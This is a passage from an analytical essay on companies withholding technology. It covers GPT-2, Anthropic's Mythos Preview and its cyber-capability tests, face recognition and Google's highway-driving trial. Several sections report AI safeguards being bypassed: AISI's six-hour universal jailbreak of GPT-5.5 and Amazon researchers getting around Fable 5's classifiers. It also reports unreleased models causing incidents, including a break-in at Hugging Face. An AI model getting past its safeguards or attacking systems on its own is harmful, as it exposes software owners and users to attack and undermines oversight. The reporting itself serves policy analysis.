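The research done in those months was useful but limited. Cornell's ratings and Middlebury's experiments gave OpenAI evidence that it lacked in February, and it used that evidence in its decisions. But OpenAI had only four partners, and in April a member of its policy team had warned that it was nowhere near having enough research to decide well. Many researchers who might have helped had to wait for the public releases. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board could choose who gets early access, which would also reassure auditors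 that they won't lose access by reporting something unflattering.

OpenAI made less progress on defences. Its detector was much less accurate than it thought necessary, and detectors help only if websites use them. OpenAI did not see the harm it feared on the public sites it was watching, either before or after the Brown copy, so there is little sign that the delay prevented any. Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*. He thought that well-founded predictions of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but that he and others had been poor at judging when they would come true and how severe the effects would be.

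The effect on norms is more impressive. Several companies waited for OpenAI even though it had no power over them, and Leahy gave up a release that would have made him famous. Shevlane also lists models that Google and Microsoft withheld over the following year, including Google's chatbot Meena, but he could not interview the people responsible, so he could not establish how much OpenAI's example had influenced their decisions. OpenAI also published a model agreement for sharing unreleased systems with researchers. However, in March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum, brought laboratories together to discuss whether they should check research for possible malicious uses before publishing it, and they did not agree.

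OpenAI's delay in opening DALL-E 2 to everyone did more to make its own service safer than to protect the public from image generators in general. When OpenAI ended the waiting list, it said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and had developed new ways to detect misuse. Those filters protected people from misuse of DALL-E 2, but by then anyone determined to make such pictures could use Stable Diffusion instead.

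## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared the model would cause harm, but it never saw that harm on the sites it monitored. Anthropic had firmer evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Outside testers were also able to compare Mythos Preview with its closest rival within weeks, which nobody could do with LaMDA or the first Claude.

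### Access for selected defenders

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to crash a program or take over a machine. According to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote many exploits without human guidance. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it.

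Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to sell models of the same class once it could block their most dangerous uses. Anthropic explained its decision immediately, unlike in 2022, when it held back its first chatbot without telling anyone why.

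Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangers in its models, expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. He also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, which makes it harder to say when it would otherwise have launched. In October 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February, which would be the earliest possible launch date (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

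Caution may explain only part of the wait. Some critics suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everybody, and its later behaviour partly supports them. When it began selling a related model in June, it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity. But a company short of chips can raise its price or ration use without turning away every customer who isn't defending important software.

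### How close GPT-5.5 came

By the end of April, OpenAI was selling its new model, GPT-5.5, to the general public. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that the UK AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that, unlike Mythos, anyone could use it.

In one of the two kinds of test used by the institute, a British government body known as AISI, a model must break into a small, deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that on the hardest of these capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had earlier given Mythos Preview 73%, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

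The other kind of test is a simulated network, which AISI calls a cyber range. In a range named The Last Ones, the model starts without a password and must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, because two models with the same 25% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least one success in about 79% of such comparisons.

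The network also had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The test therefore shows that both models could attack a poorly protected company once they had access to its network, but not that either could defeat a well-defended one.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three of ten for GPT-5.5. Chance could explain the difference, since two equally good models with nine completions between them would split them at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, an attack on a simulated industrial plant, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

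Combining many tests gives better evidence of a lead. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI merged about 15 sets of results, most of them on writing exploits, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. At the usual pace, the industry would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026.

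Epoch AI also explains why observers had disagreed. Some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received the stronger version in April. Several of the older tests were also so easy that they could not separate good models from very good ones.

Mythos Preview's lead is less certain in finding flaws than in exploiting them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. The security firm XBOW rated Mythos Preview a major advance but found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. An attacker with enough time and money could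 therefore get some of the withheld model's benefit from a model already on sale.

### The delay for each meaning of "comparable"

Anthropic put its Fable 5 model on general sale on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which only selected defenders could use. Separate programs called classifiers check requests to Fable 5, and an older, weaker model answers those about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry. The public therefore got a Mythos-class model for office work and programming, but not for hacking.

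The table takes mid-February as the earliest date on which Anthropic could have released, and the announcement of 7 April as a later alternative.

| What the public was waiting for | What ended the wait | Delay from mid-February | Delay from 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model about as good at hacking as the preliminary Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5, by 30 April | At most 2.4 months | At most 0.8 months |
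| A Mythos-class model for ordinary work | Fable 5, 9 June | 3.7 months | 2.1 months |
| A model nearly as good at exploits as the April version | GLM-5.3, by October | About 8 months | About 6 months |

According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. The last row assumes that the public could use GLM-5.3 to exploit flaws. The row's dates could be weeks too late, because GLM-5.3 was available before Anthropic assessed it.

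Some combinations in the table make more sense than others, because Anthropic kept improving the model. The February version was probably closer to the preliminary version, which GPT-5.5 matched by the end of April, so the delay for that level of skill was at most about two and a half months. The stronger version existed by April, and its nearest known match came about six months later, at the early end of Graham's forecast. If the February version was fit to sell, the delay for people who wanted the model for ordinary work was close to four months.

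The first row also depends on whether people could get past GPT-5.5's own safeguards. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model comply with a wide range of forbidden requests. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

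Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 went on general sale and no catastrophe followed, which suggests that Anthropic could have released the preliminary version with similar safeguards. This argument does not extend to the April version. Epoch AI thinks wide access to it would probably have forced companies to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

### What the interval bought

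Anthropic withheld the model to give defenders time. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. It also reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

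Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as severe as the model had estimated. By then Anthropic had reported about 530 severe flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them, or 14%. Counting flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance puts the share repaired at about 6%.

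The count was taken early, since a severe flaw took two weeks on average to repair and many reports were recent. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Software developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, but Fable 5 went on sale only 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Fable 5's classifiers gave maintainers more time by keeping the most dangerous skills from the public, though only until a rival offered those skills without such controls.

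It is also unclear how many of these repairs required a withheld model. In three weeks, customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws in their own code with Opus 4.7, which anybody could buy. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded a far higher number of severe flaws than usual in April and May, but could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from the sudden spending by Anthropic and others on the search. The wait helped most where companies could fix their own software quickly. Elsewhere, a longer wait would have achieved little without more people to write and test repairs.

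Anthropic also used the months to build safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

The timing of the launch raises doubt about how firm Anthropic's standard was. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it called its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. The last tests may have finished that week. Anthropic may also have settled for less than it wanted, since it had asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones it launched blocked many harmless requests.

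Amodei defended the decision in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had written that Anthropic, in its response to a backlash over its leaked proposal for an AI safety law, was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. Amodei listed nine choices, including holding back Mythos, that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He argued that a company can raise the industry's standards by showing that it can build AI responsibly, but only if it is among the leaders.

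The dates support Amodei's claim about the lead, because GPT-5.5 reached the market while Anthropic was waiting. They aren't relevant to Calvin's complaint, which was about a bill. Amodei's argument also makes it hard to say when restraint should stop, since a company that must stay near the front can't hold back much longer than its lead lasts.

### Washington withdraws the model

The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

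The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By phrasing requests in a particular way, they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models already on sale, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order withdrew a product from the public while the same capability remained available in other models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt the release of new models.

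Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The government let a group of American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned that the controls could return.

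Anthropic wanted to sell during the 19 days, so they were not an example of restraint. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

The episode shows that a government gains little by stopping one supplier. While the controls were in force, OpenAI released an improved version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. Epoch AI considers this test too easy for the best models, so the scores are weak evidence that the two were equal, but they still make the different treatment puzzling. Axios mentions reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration played a part.

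Later that month the government applied pressure more widely. At its request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not "optimal". President Trump had also signed an order in June creating a voluntary scheme for developers to offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. A government can delay several companies at once this way, including unwilling ones, but only if it has influence over them.

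### Open weights as the outer limit

Chinese developers of open-weight models are largely outside that reach. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. The gap is smaller on general benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

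These lags set a rough upper limit on how long a leader can delay a capability by withholding it, because nobody can recall published weights. A leader that withheld a new hacking capability today could expect to keep it from the public for about half a year if every other closed developer did the same.

The limit could be somewhat longer. Raschka measured how far open-weight models lag behind models on sale, but the leading laboratories often have better ones in private. If a company keeps a model for four months before selling it, and open-weight developers take another three months to match it, nobody can download an equivalent until seven months after the company first had it. Followers also cannot distil a model that has not been released. Anthropic tried to prevent distillation even after release, with a classifier in Fable 5 that detects attempts and passes the suspicious requests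 to the older model.

Both lags could change. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then beat that trend. The lag may grow for a while when the leaders make a sudden jump, then shrink just as suddenly if followers find the same method.

Anthropic has kept its strictest limits in place even though open-weight models are catching up. Its current model on general sale, Fable 5.2, still passes many questions about hacking and biology to weaker models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams can apply for fuller access to Mythos 5.2. By December 2026, Anthropic had therefore held back unrestricted use of this class of model for about ten months. In May, Graham predicted that within a year Mythos "will probably look quite dumb" beside newer models. Even when a rival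 gives the public the older level of skill, the public still has to wait for the newer level.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Withholding a model from the public limits who can use it, but the company and its partners can still put it to work. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search other people's software for weeks before announcing it, and its partners used it for security work while everyone else waited.

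By November 2026, staff at the laboratories were arguing over the gap between the models their companies had and the ones they sold. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their products and were struggling to make them safe enough to sell. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may have been more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But there is no doubt that stronger private models existed, because an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

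Keeping a model private prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still cause harm by its own actions. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. A model that can attack computers needs only a network connection and a badly designed test to reach a real target. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

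Private use can also widen the gap that restraint is meant to manage, because a laboratory whose best model writes code and runs experiments may build the next one sooner than a rival that has only the version on sale. Some people who spoke to Mills expected the companies to sell access through narrower products for business, science or mathematics. The public would then get some of the benefits of the strongest models without direct access to them.

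### Replacing one firm's restraint with several

OpenAI began holding back too. In August, Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that OpenAI was pausing development of some advanced models while it checked whether they behaved as intended. Siegler also noted less flattering explanations, including a shortage of computing power and wanting to control spending before going public. At the end of September, OpenAI was holding back its newest model over security risks, according to Daily Baltic's *AI developers face a classic prisoner’s dilemma* (2026), which summarises a column by the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port. OpenAI has since adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases further, a spokesperson told Mills.

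If two leaders both hold back, each needs a reason to expect the other to keep waiting. Port described a proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would cover the leading developers but so far has no means of enforcement. As one remedy, each company could deposit money or intellectual property rights with an independent intermediary, under strict conditions that outsiders could verify. This would be a costly signal in CSET's sense, because a company that broke its word would lose its deposit.

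After the June shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Companies and governments might use such a scale to agree in advance on when a flaw in the safeguards justifies withdrawing a model, but it would not determine how capable a model may be.

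On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and had exposed the weakness of Leahy's copy of GPT-2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which improves abilities that perplexity does not capture.

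Even a well-measured limit would bind only the companies that accepted it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all held back, the public could no longer get the technology from the least cautious of them and would have to wait until an outsider caught up. On Raschka's figures, that would take about three months for general ability beyond what is already on sale, plus whatever time the outsiders lost by having no new model to distil. A longer joint delay would require the Chinese developers to take part or have their own reason to wait.

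## Face recognition and hands-off driving

Google shelved a tool that could name a stranger from a photograph and a system that drove a car on the highway while a person behind the wheel kept watch, and it never released either. A tiny start-up later sold a similar face recognition tool to the police, and Tesla offered a similar driving system to owners of its cars. Unlike that start-up, Anthropic's closest rivals in 2026 were other laboratories with billions of dollars to spend.

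### The tool Google and Facebook withheld

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until 2011 and then its chairman, was already wary of face recognition in 2010. Users had just criticised Google over Buzz, a social network that by default published a list of the people each user emailed most. According to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*, Google decided not to launch face recognition until it had tested the technology more thoroughly. Schmidt promised that any work in the area would be "highly, highly planned, discussed and reviewed".

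By May 2011 Schmidt was talking about privacy instead of testing. Newser's *Google* (2011) reports that at a Google conference he called the rapid growth of surprisingly accurate face recognition "very concerning" and said the company was unlikely to build a database of faces. He also predicted that "some company" would cross that line. On 31 May he told another conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built, looked at and decided to stop. Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, which quotes him, expresses little trust in his assurances. Google never let outsiders try the tool, so there is no independent evidence of how well it worked.

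Facebook had a similar tool but did not release it. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book about face recognition, describes an engineer at Facebook's headquarters in early 2017 with a smartphone on the brim of his cap. The phone spoke the names of colleagues he looked at. In 2021 Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Facebook's parent company, Meta, told an internal meeting that identifying someone at a dinner party this way was "hugely controversial". He called widespread access "a debate we need to have with the public", according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*.

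In WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy*, Hill points out that neither company is known for being especially protective of privacy. But they had little to gain from a release. Both relied on advertising revenue, which a tool for naming strangers would have done little to increase, and both were already being criticized for how they handled personal data.

### How a tiny firm built it

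Clearview AI, led by the Australian engineer Hoan Ton-That, launched its app in 2017, according to Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023). The reporter Kashmir Hill heard about the company through a tip in 2019. Clearview was hard to contact, and people who knew about it did not want to talk (Hendrix, *Your Face Belongs to Us*, 2023). In January 2020 Hill revealed that the company had gathered more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other websites, and that American police were using them to identify suspects.

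Hill first assumed that Clearview had invented a better algorithm. She later concluded that it had made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one", because it was willing to do what Google and Facebook were not.

People had posted billions of pictures on public web pages, often beside their names, and a simple program can copy such pages automatically. Clearview therefore did not need the private photograph collections that Google and Facebook held. Many websites' terms of use forbid this copying, but an unknown start-up has less reason to worry about breaking them than a company that runs a large website itself.

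The methods were public too. Modern face recognition uses a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to turn each photograph into a short list of numbers. Developers train it on many pictures of each person until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. To identify a stranger, the program converts the new photograph into a list and looks for the closest lists in its database.

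Facebook's researchers published DeepFace, a neural network for recognising faces, in 2014, and Google's published another, FaceNet, in 2015. Hill reported that Clearview derived its algorithm from academic papers. FaceNet can store each face in 128 bytes, so the face data for three billion photographs would take up 384 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Google and Facebook held back the product but published much of what a rival needed to build it, as Google later did with chatbots.

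Clearview also found customers in the police, who had an immediate use for the tool and a reason to keep quiet about it. Officers used it to investigate crimes from shoplifting to murder and child sexual exploitation. *Your Face Is Not Your Own* (Hill, 2021) explains that governments often avoid alerting criminals to new investigative methods, and that Clearview's founders worried about how people would react to their product. Selling to the police let them build a business before the public could object. Google would have faced those objections as soon as it launched a face search engine for its users.

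### How much of the wait was restraint

Clearview launched about six years after Schmidt's announcement, but Google's restraint explains only part of that gap, because face recognition was much less accurate in 2011.

Naming a stranger is especially hard because the number of mistakes grows with the size of the database. Suppose a program confuses two people once per million comparisons. If it compares a face with a user's 500 friends, it will produce a false match about once in 2,000 searches, but if it compares the face with three billion photographs, it will produce about 3,000 false matches in every search. It can list the closest matches first, but the right person may not be near the top.

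The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested how often face recognition programs fail to find a person who is in the database. The best programs failed in about 5% of searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Most of the improvement came after 2014, when developers adopted neural networks. The institute mainly used police photographs, which are clearer than street pictures, so a tool for naming passers-by would have failed more often in every year.

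The table gives the delay for several dates on which a leader's tool might have become good enough to sell, assuming Clearview launched in mid-2017.

| When a leader's tool was good enough | Delay until Clearview's launch |
|---|---|
| May 2011, when Schmidt said Google had built one | About 6 years |
| June 2014, when Facebook presented DeepFace | About 3 years |
| June 2015, when Google presented FaceNet | About 2 years |
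| Early 2017, when Facebook's engineer wore the cap | A few months |

Restraint most plausibly accounts for two to three years of the delay, and poor accuracy for the other three or four. This split is approximate, because Google might have improved its tool faster if it had intended to launch it. Schmidt also thought the technology was surprisingly accurate in 2011, and even a tool that often failed might have been useful for identifying people with many photographs online.

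These figures apply to the police, since ordinary people could not buy Clearview's app. In Russia, the public did not have to wait for Clearview, because the start-up NTechLab opened an app called FindFace in 2016. It let anyone compare a photograph with profiles on the social network VKontakte. PimEyes, a website that searches for faces across the wider internet, later became available to anyone willing to pay. If FindFace counts as a substitute, each delay in the table is about a year shorter, and the last one disappears.

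### After Clearview

Hill reports that Facebook, LinkedIn, Venmo and Google sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop. But by 2023 its database had grown to 30 billion photographs. European regulators have fined it, and Australia's privacy regulator ordered it in 2021 to delete pictures of Australians. Such orders are hard to enforce against a foreign company, and Clearview disputes that European privacy law applies to it.

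A 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans had more effect. Clearview settled a lawsuit brought under that law in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies and individuals in the United States. American police can still use face recognition in most places. Hill told WHYY about a man who spent a night in jail because he looked like someone else.

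Google has still not released a tool for naming strangers. When ChatGPT threatened its business, it launched its own chatbot, Bard, within months. Clearview posed no comparable threat, because a police department that bought Clearview's app kept using Google's search engine. Facebook even retreated for a time. In 2021 it closed the system that suggested names for people in users' photographs and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people.

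Meta has since come closer to a release. The Information reported in May 2025 that Meta was working on face recognition for its smart glasses. In June 2026 WIRED found code for a feature called NameTag in the glasses' companion app (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). Meta had added some components as early as January but did not appear to have switched the feature on, and it said it was only exploring the technology. The software was on 50 million phones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). Meta had removed the code by 8 June (Miller, 2026, *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

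Meta could have ended its restraint quickly, because a single update can turn code already on millions of phones into a product. Holding back also no longer keeps determined people from using face recognition. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to PimEyes to identify strangers. But they had to assemble the system themselves, and many more people would use such a feature if it came with the glasses.

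### Google's highway trial

With hands-off driving, Google had a more specific reason for stopping. Its engineers had filmed people using the system.

Google's self-driving car project concentrated on highways between 2011 and 2013, according to its director's statement to the US Senate (Urmson, 2016, *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*). John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, said Google had seen a highway system as a quick way to reach the market (Arab News, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*).

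In autumn 2012 Google lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for their commutes. They drove to the highway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the self-driving system. Google told them to be ready to take over at any moment. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), they signed forms promising to pay full attention and knew they were on camera.

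The volunteers liked the system. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. In a talk described in *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars* (Vanian, 2016), Urmson recalled that a Porsche owner who had called the project "stupid" did not want to give the car back. He said 140 employees were testing the cars.

But the volunteers soon stopped watching the road. At 65 miles per hour, one turned round to search the back seat for a laptop and charge a phone. Others put on make-up, played with their phones or fell asleep. Krafcik said Google decided, a couple of days after the napping incident, to work only on cars that needed no human help. Waymo also gives a commercial and social reason for the decision, which is that a fully automatic car could carry people who cannot drive.

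A driver who has stopped paying attention needs time to work out what is happening before taking control. Waymo cites research in which this took five to eight seconds, and another study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 0.3 miles in 17 seconds.

Improving the automatic system can therefore make the car more dangerous. Suppose an early version needs the driver to take over once every 1,000 miles, and a nervous driver fails to do so one time in a hundred. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. A better version needs the driver only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver has learned to trust it and now fails to take over one time in five. That car crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often, even though its system makes a tenth as many mistakes. The danger falls again only when the system is so reliable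 that it hardly needs a driver, which is what Google decided to aim for.

### Autopilot reaches the road

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. It kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one in front, but the driver was still responsible for watching the road. After a Tesla owner died in a crash in 2016, a Google executive quoted by The Robot Report said, "Back in 2012 we had a technology that was very similar." Business Insider reports that Google had also called its system AutoPilot.

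Tesla's release came three years after Google's trial began, so Google's decision delayed the technology by three years at most. The delay was probably shorter, because Google did not make cars and its test vehicles carried laser scanners that cost tens of thousands of dollars. It would have needed cheaper sensors and a carmaker willing to install them. If getting both had taken two years, Google's restraint delayed the technology by about one year.

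The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, later examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. About half were irrelevant, the fault of another driver or impossible to assess. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, although an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.
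- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident.

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how little the drivers did to avoid them. In 109 cases, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. Among 135 crashes with enough data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

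These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. Google's volunteers had behaved in much the same way three years before Tesla's release, despite training, signed promises and a camera pointed at them. Google was therefore right that people would stop supervising a system that usually worked.

But the crash data do not show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA did not count the crashes that Autopilot prevented, and it could not work out a reliable crash rate. Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report.

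The data also give less support to Google's broader conclusion that carmakers should abandon human supervision. NHTSA calls Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to steer and stopped steering if they persisted, whereas other makers' systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed. Better designs might have kept more drivers attentive, though NHTSA does not show how much safer the other systems were.

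### What Tesla and Waymo sell now

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2.03 million of its US cars with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings to drivers. By January 2026 it had updated 98.8% of them (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). But the regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation into whether the update worked in April 2024, on the same day it closed its original one (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

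A California judge ruled in December 2025 that the name Autopilot was misleading. The next month Tesla stopped offering Autopilot in the United States, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla still sells Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also needs a driver's supervision. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars with this system, after reports that they had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) gives a total of 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

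The regulator is also examining crashes in glare, fog and similar conditions. NHTSA (2026) found that the system failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver too late to react. A driver who has stopped watching the road is especially dangerous in these conditions, because the cameras may miss a car ahead that the driver could have seen.

Waymo's cars carry passengers without anyone at the wheel. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles this way, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The 82% reduction is 841 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes instead of the 1,026 or so expected with human drivers.

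Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts crashes regardless of fault. The comparison favours Waymo by enough that modest errors would not reverse it. The results may not hold elsewhere, because the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Some problems also remain without a human supervisor. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

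Tesla has since started its own robotaxi service. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that NHTSA is reviewing a petition alleging that these cars speed in school zones, and that the agency puts the number of affected cars at about 1,000. Crash counts for Tesla's robotaxis and its customers' supervised cars cannot be compared directly with Waymo's because the operating conditions are too different.

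### Why being right did not prevent the release

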